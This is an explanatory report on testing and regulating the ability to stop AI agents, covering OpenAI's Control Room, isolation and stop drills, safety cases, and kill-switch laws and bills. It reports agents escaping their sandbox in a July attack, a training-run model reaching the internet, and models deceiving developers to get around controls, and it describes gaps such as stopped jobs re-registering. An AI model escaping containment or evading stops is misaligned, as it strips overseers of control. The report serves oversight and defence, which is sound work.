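
On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced an external stop. The company claims that within 35 seconds of the order, its Control Room system can prevent a research job from getting any more output from a model, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*.

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) reports that when a researcher starts a job, the job registers with Control Room and receives an identifier. The job sends this identifier with every request to a model, and the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. Control Room denies permission once a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job. The delay arises because the software can reuse a recent permission for a short time. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to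 zero.

At the average rate of the July attack, agents would take one or two actions in 35 seconds. That delay is much shorter than on 19 July, when more than five hours passed between the alarm and the first stops. But the 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order, so they exclude the time people take to notice a problem and decide what to do.

Control Room also stops less than the billing company's claim requires. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the job's own process may keep running after it loses access to the model, so a command the agent had already issued could continue. Control Room covers OpenAI's research, so it would not stop a customer's agent either.

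If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests to models until it recovers. This rule applied to research on frontier models in November, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The article also reports that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system.

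OpenAI has published no independent test of any of this, nor any figures on how often it has used Control Room or how many false alarms have stopped a job. An outside tester could check the main claims fairly easily:

- stop a job when traffic is heaviest, and record when the last output arrives;
- disable Control Room and confirm that every model stops answering;
- start a model without registering it, and time how long OpenAI takes to find it;
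- check whether the code of a stopped job can register again as a new job.

The last check matters because the code is still running and could start again. If Control Room gave it a new identifier, the stop would have achieved very little, even though it worked as described.

### Isolation with one layer lost

In the isolation test, testers assume that one layer has already failed. They might begin with administrator rights inside the billing agent's container, then with a gap in the network filter, then with a stolen key to another account. Each time, they try to send a harmless message to an outside server that the company controls, and the remaining layers should block it.

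The attackers should include the most capable models available to the company, as well as people. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now has teams of its strongest models attack its research systems continuously. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's September guidelines go further and recommend attacking every service a model could access during training, including stored copies of the web.

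A failed attack can't be turned into a probability, so the testers should report what they tried, with which models and for how long. For example, they could report that two people and ten agents found no route in 200 hours.

### What comes back after a stop

A supervisor program may restart an agent within seconds, but a monthly job could restart it weeks later. Testers can move the clock forward in a copy of the system instead of waiting. They try each old credential, including any that the agent created or passed to a helper, and look for programs, queued commands and connections that survived the shutdown.

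The company should run this test after each kind of stop it plans to use. A stop that kills the billing agent's container might pass while one that blocks its calls to the model fails, because the blocked harness could retry an old command when access returns.

### Drills with the real staff

In a stop drill, the staff on duty have to notice a problem, identify it and use the real switch. A tester could have a scripted copy of the billing agent start deleting rows from a decoy table. Only a few people would know about the drill, and one of them could call it off if a real emergency began.

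Drills should happen at random hours, including nights and weekends. In some of them, the engineer who normally gives the order to stop the agent should be unreachable. In others, a tester could telephone the person on duty, pose as a manager and demand that they stop the agent, to see whether anyone checks the caller's identity. Some alarms should turn out to be harmless, so that the company learns what damage a needless stop does.

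A test could use OpenAI's two 30-minute limits, one for alerting staff and one for ruling out a false alarm, as its pass condition. The limits apply to reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

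The September incident shows why the company should time each stage separately. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the agent's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That would easily pass the first half of the test. But the run continued for about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, so nearly nine-tenths of the delay came after human review began.

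OpenAI has also replayed the recorded activity from July through its expanded monitoring, which alerted the security team around 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. A replay like this tests only the software. OpenAI would learn more by sending the replayed alert to the people on duty without telling them it was a recording.

An agent's parts often run at several companies, so a shutdown drill may need their help. The billing company would have to ask its cloud operator and model provider to take part, ideally through their contracts. Perez found no law that obliges companies sharing a deployment to cooperate in stopping it. He proposes a plan, made before deployment, that binds every party whose help would be needed to stop the agent.

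Twelve successful drills in a year would show only that the staff fail less than about 22% of the time, at 95% confidence. Drills are more useful for finding faults such as a missing phone number, a locked account or a team that thought another team was in charge.

### Recovering from the stop

For the recovery test, the testers stop the billing agent while it is moving records between two databases. Staff then have to find out which records moved, repair any left half-changed, and send out the day's bills without the agent. The testers compare the result with an untouched copy of the data.

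The company should decide beforehand how much service it needs while the agent is off. Perez thinks the law should require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum service during an AI stoppage, such as enough to triage patients or authorise payments. That is a better target than restoring everything at once, because pressure to do so may lead staff to restart an agent that is still unsafe.

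The testers should then try to restart the agent without approval, using an ordinary engineer's account. If they succeed, the company fails the test even if the agent behaves perfectly afterwards.

### When to repeat the tests

The company should repeat the stop requests and isolation attacks when it switches to a new model or a new version of the old one, because the results of both depend on what the model does. It can keep its earlier results for external stops that the agent can't influence. Since a provider may change a model without announcing it, the company should also send a small set of stop requests every day and look for a sudden change in how the agent responds.

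A new tool can start programs or reach systems that the old stop does not cover, so the company should update the inventory and repeat the external-stop, isolation and leftover-access tests. A new permission or credential needs the same tests, but the external-stop test can be a short run that shows revoking the credential works. After a network change, staff should check that the agent is still cut off and that they can still reach the switch.

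Running more copies calls for a new external-stop test at the larger number, and a new on-call team calls for a drill. Some tests should also be repeated regularly even when nothing seems to have changed, such as an automatic stop of a spare copy every day, a drill every month and a complete test every year.

### Who should do the testing

The company can run the repetitive tests itself, as long as it records every attempt and lets an outsider inspect the logs. Independent testers are most valuable for the hidden items, the isolation attacks and the drills. Engineers who built a control usually test the failures they thought of, and staff who organise their own drill know when it is coming.

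Independence matters more for the largest developers. Perez observes that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google design the tests of their own models, interpret the results and decide how much outsiders can examine, although they have a financial interest in keeping those models running. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories with the same access as employees and a right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this, but only voluntarily.

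Some US states are moving in the same direction. California issued an order in September 2026 calling for independent verification. Connecticut will run a pilot from 2027 to 2030 in which a state department can approve up to five organisations to check whether AI models meet standards for reducing risk. Developers can decline to take part, and the organisations cannot force them to give access. The results will be admissible only in certain private lawsuits, so the state will not be able to use them to enforce its own rules.

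### From test results to a safety case

A list of passed tests does not explain why the agent is safe enough to use. A safety case does this by dividing the main claim into smaller ones, attaching evidence to each and identifying what might make the evidence misleading. For the billing agent, the main claim might be that the company can stop it before it does serious and lasting damage:

| Supporting claim | Main evidence | An assumption that could be false |
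|---|---|---|
| Staff know about every copy | Inventory test | The outside records are complete |
| The stop ends every copy within 60 seconds | External-stop and leftover-access tests | Emergencies resemble the tests |
| The agent can't interfere with the stop | Isolation test | The attackers were at least as capable as the agent |
| Staff will order a stop in time | Stop drills | Real trouble sets off an alarm |
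| Stopping will not cause serious harm | Recovery test | Staff can manage without the agent for long enough |

The last column is probably the most useful, because OpenAI's safety case for its September training run rested on assumptions that turned out to be false. For each of its own assumptions, the billing company should decide how it would learn that the assumption had failed and what it would do next. If it discovers a copy that was missing from its inventory, for example, it should pause the agent until it knows why.

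### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* appeared on 28 September 2026, eight days after the agent reached the outside chatbot. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new generation of models is complex, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

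The guidelines cover training, containing and monitoring the model. Developers should stop rewarding models for cheating on tasks. They should also set limits on how often a model can recognise that it is being tested, and block the run when a model exceeds them. They should store records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should each be able to veto a run, and the managers responsible for it should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

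A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time. This rule would not have stopped the run on 20 September, because somebody did acknowledge that alert. A safer rule would pause the run after 30 minutes unless a person had recorded a reason for believing the alert was false.

The proposal covers training only, so it sets no conditions for agents that OpenAI's employees or customers use. In November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Control Room connects the two ideas by requiring every research job that uses agents to have an approved safety case. If OpenAI enforces this consistently, it could withdraw approval and stop the job in the same system.

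The main weakness is that OpenAI's own managers write the argument, judge it and hold the vetoes. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi was unsure the plan would be enough, but thought that carrying it out in full would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice. The commentator also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which could provide some outside review.

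OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since suggested extending the principle to the whole industry. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass an agreed level of capability. OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce this and what role governments would have. It favours measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't verify the scores it has published, which come from its internal code.

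### How many organisations are ready

There is little evidence about how many organisations could pass tests like these. The main figure still comes from the Kiteworks survey, in which 79% of 459 respondents had no tested way to shut down an active agent. Kiteworks had predicted 60%, according to ITPro.

Kiteworks, a vendor, published the survey in its own annual report. The figure combines organisations that have no means of stopping an agent with those that have one but have never tested it, who could fix the problem much more easily. The remaining 21%, or about 96 respondents, may have tested a stop only once on a single agent, and nobody checked their answers by asking them to stop one.

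The survey is still roughly consistent with what happened at OpenAI. Although OpenAI had far more expertise than most companies, it did not announce a central stop for its research jobs until almost four months after the July attack.

### Seven binding instruments out of forty

In his survey, Perez looked for three kinds of binding provision: a public authority's power to order a stop, a private company's duty to carry one out, and a requirement to build systems so that they can be stopped. He found at least one of these in seven instruments: the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act.

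The proportion depends on how Perez counted. His forty entries include thirteen US state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a stop. If those laws counted as one entry, the proportion would be seven out of 28, or a quarter. The forty also include voluntary company policies, which could hardly contain a binding legal duty. Perez acknowledges that the list is probably incomplete.

But some of the seven have little to do with stopping a dangerous agent. The California law requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. The Chinese rules mainly concern illegal content and the suspension of online services, although one set requires a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop its service and keep the records. Only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean laws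 provide a way to stop a system that is already running.

Those three laws and the main voluntary standards compare as follows:

| Instrument | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Binding, with a delayed start | A stop button or similar procedure that brings a high-risk system to a safe state |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | In force | An emergency shutdown when the head of a central agency requests one to prevent imminent harm to people, unless there is good cause to refuse |
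| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | In force since March 2026 | Repair, suspension or recall after a serious incident, which state agencies can also order |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Ways to disengage or deactivate a system that departs from its intended use, and people responsible for doing so |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Voluntary | A framework for keeping automated AI systems controllable, including how control passes from one party to another |
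| IEEE 7009 | Voluntary | Methods for designing and testing fail-safe mechanisms in autonomous systems |

NIST is the US government's standards institute, while ISO, IEC and IEEE are international bodies that write technical standards. Perez's survey omits the last two documents in the table. Neither is binding, but both deal more directly with engineering than most of the laws do, and the billing company could use them when designing its tests.

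### The EU's stop button

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to include a way for people to interrupt it. The provider must also assess, in its technical documents, the measures needed for human oversight. Results from the seven tests would be good evidence for that assessment.

However, the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The billing agent would probably not count as high-risk even once the rules apply.

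Perez mainly objects that the Act treats an AI system as if it had a single stop button. The Act doesn't define a safe state or set an order for stopping the parts of an agent. The person assigned to oversee the system can press the button, but no public authority can order anyone to do so. Authorities can have a system withdrawn or recalled, but that is slower.

The Act can also put the duty on a company that cannot stop the model. A business that substantially modifies a high-risk system or sells it under its own name takes over the provider's duties. The original developer may still run the model and be the only one able to stop it, but it owes the new provider only cooperation and technical help, which the Act ties mainly to proving compliance.

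The European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers could remove a dangerous model from the market, but they are not designed to stop a particular agent within minutes.

### What US law leaves out

The United States has no federal law that requires companies to be able to stop an AI system. A June 2026 executive order set up voluntary government access to new models before release. The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September recommends internal controls and outside audits but contains nothing about stopping a system.

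California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to report serious incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around its controls. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Neither law gives the agency that receives the report any power to stop the model.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and every derivative they controlled. In some circumstances, it would also have covered operators of large computing clusters. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

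Perez found that the frontier safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cover delaying or withholding models, but none commits the company to being able to stop a model that is already running. OpenAI has now built such a control for its research, although the policy Perez examined did not require it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed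 rules.

The duty would apply to companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. After a serious incident, the department could order a company to limit or shut down its system. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would verify this through an audit, an inspection or similar means.

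A company could ask for the order to be reconsidered within 48 hours, but would have to obey it in the meantime. Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for failing to follow an order.

The checks after an order are a strength, since most of the laws in Perez's survey do not require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped. But the bill does not require anyone to test the switch before an emergency. It also excuses a technical defect that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. A company that never tested its switch might discover a defect only when the government ordered a shutdown, and could still avoid a fine by repairing it within 30 days.

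The bill may also fail to cover the incident that prompted it. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says that the bill addresses the attack on Hugging Face. But the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that attack began in an internal test. The government would have to argue that the agents left the test when they left their sandbox. Congress could settle the question by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

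Perez raises other objections. The government could act only after an incident, not when one was imminent. An order would have no time limit and no conditions for restarting the system. It would also apply only to the company that operates the AI, not to the computing providers or gateways that might be able to cut the AI off faster.

Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point doubts that a general switch is practical. She told ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centres, and that "you'd have to find all of it" before shutting it down. That is a good argument against promising to stop every copy of a model, but the bill would mostly require a developer to control the service it runs itself. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security sees the bill as a minimum standard that would let customers rely on controls they can verify instead of a vendor's word,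 but customers would have little to verify without required tests.

When Perez finished his paper in early October, the bill was with a House subcommittee and had one cosponsor.

### The other bills in Congress

The Stop Rogue AI Act, which members of both parties introduced on 15 September, would have NIST develop standards, guidelines and best practices for controlling AI agents. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who supports the bill, said that agents were "running loose in our networks" and that nobody could see them or verify who had built them. This bill could help the billing company more directly than any other before Congress, because the company is far too small for the AI Kill Switch Act to cover. NIST could include tests and pass conditions in the standards, but following the standards would probably be voluntary unless a regulator or customer required it.

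Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House on 24 September, arguing that people must remain in control of complex AI systems. Eight days earlier, the Senate had blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill of the same name. ITPro expected it could be months before President Trump signed any of these bills. Gary Barlet's objection that a switch could cause economic harm also applies to an emergency button.
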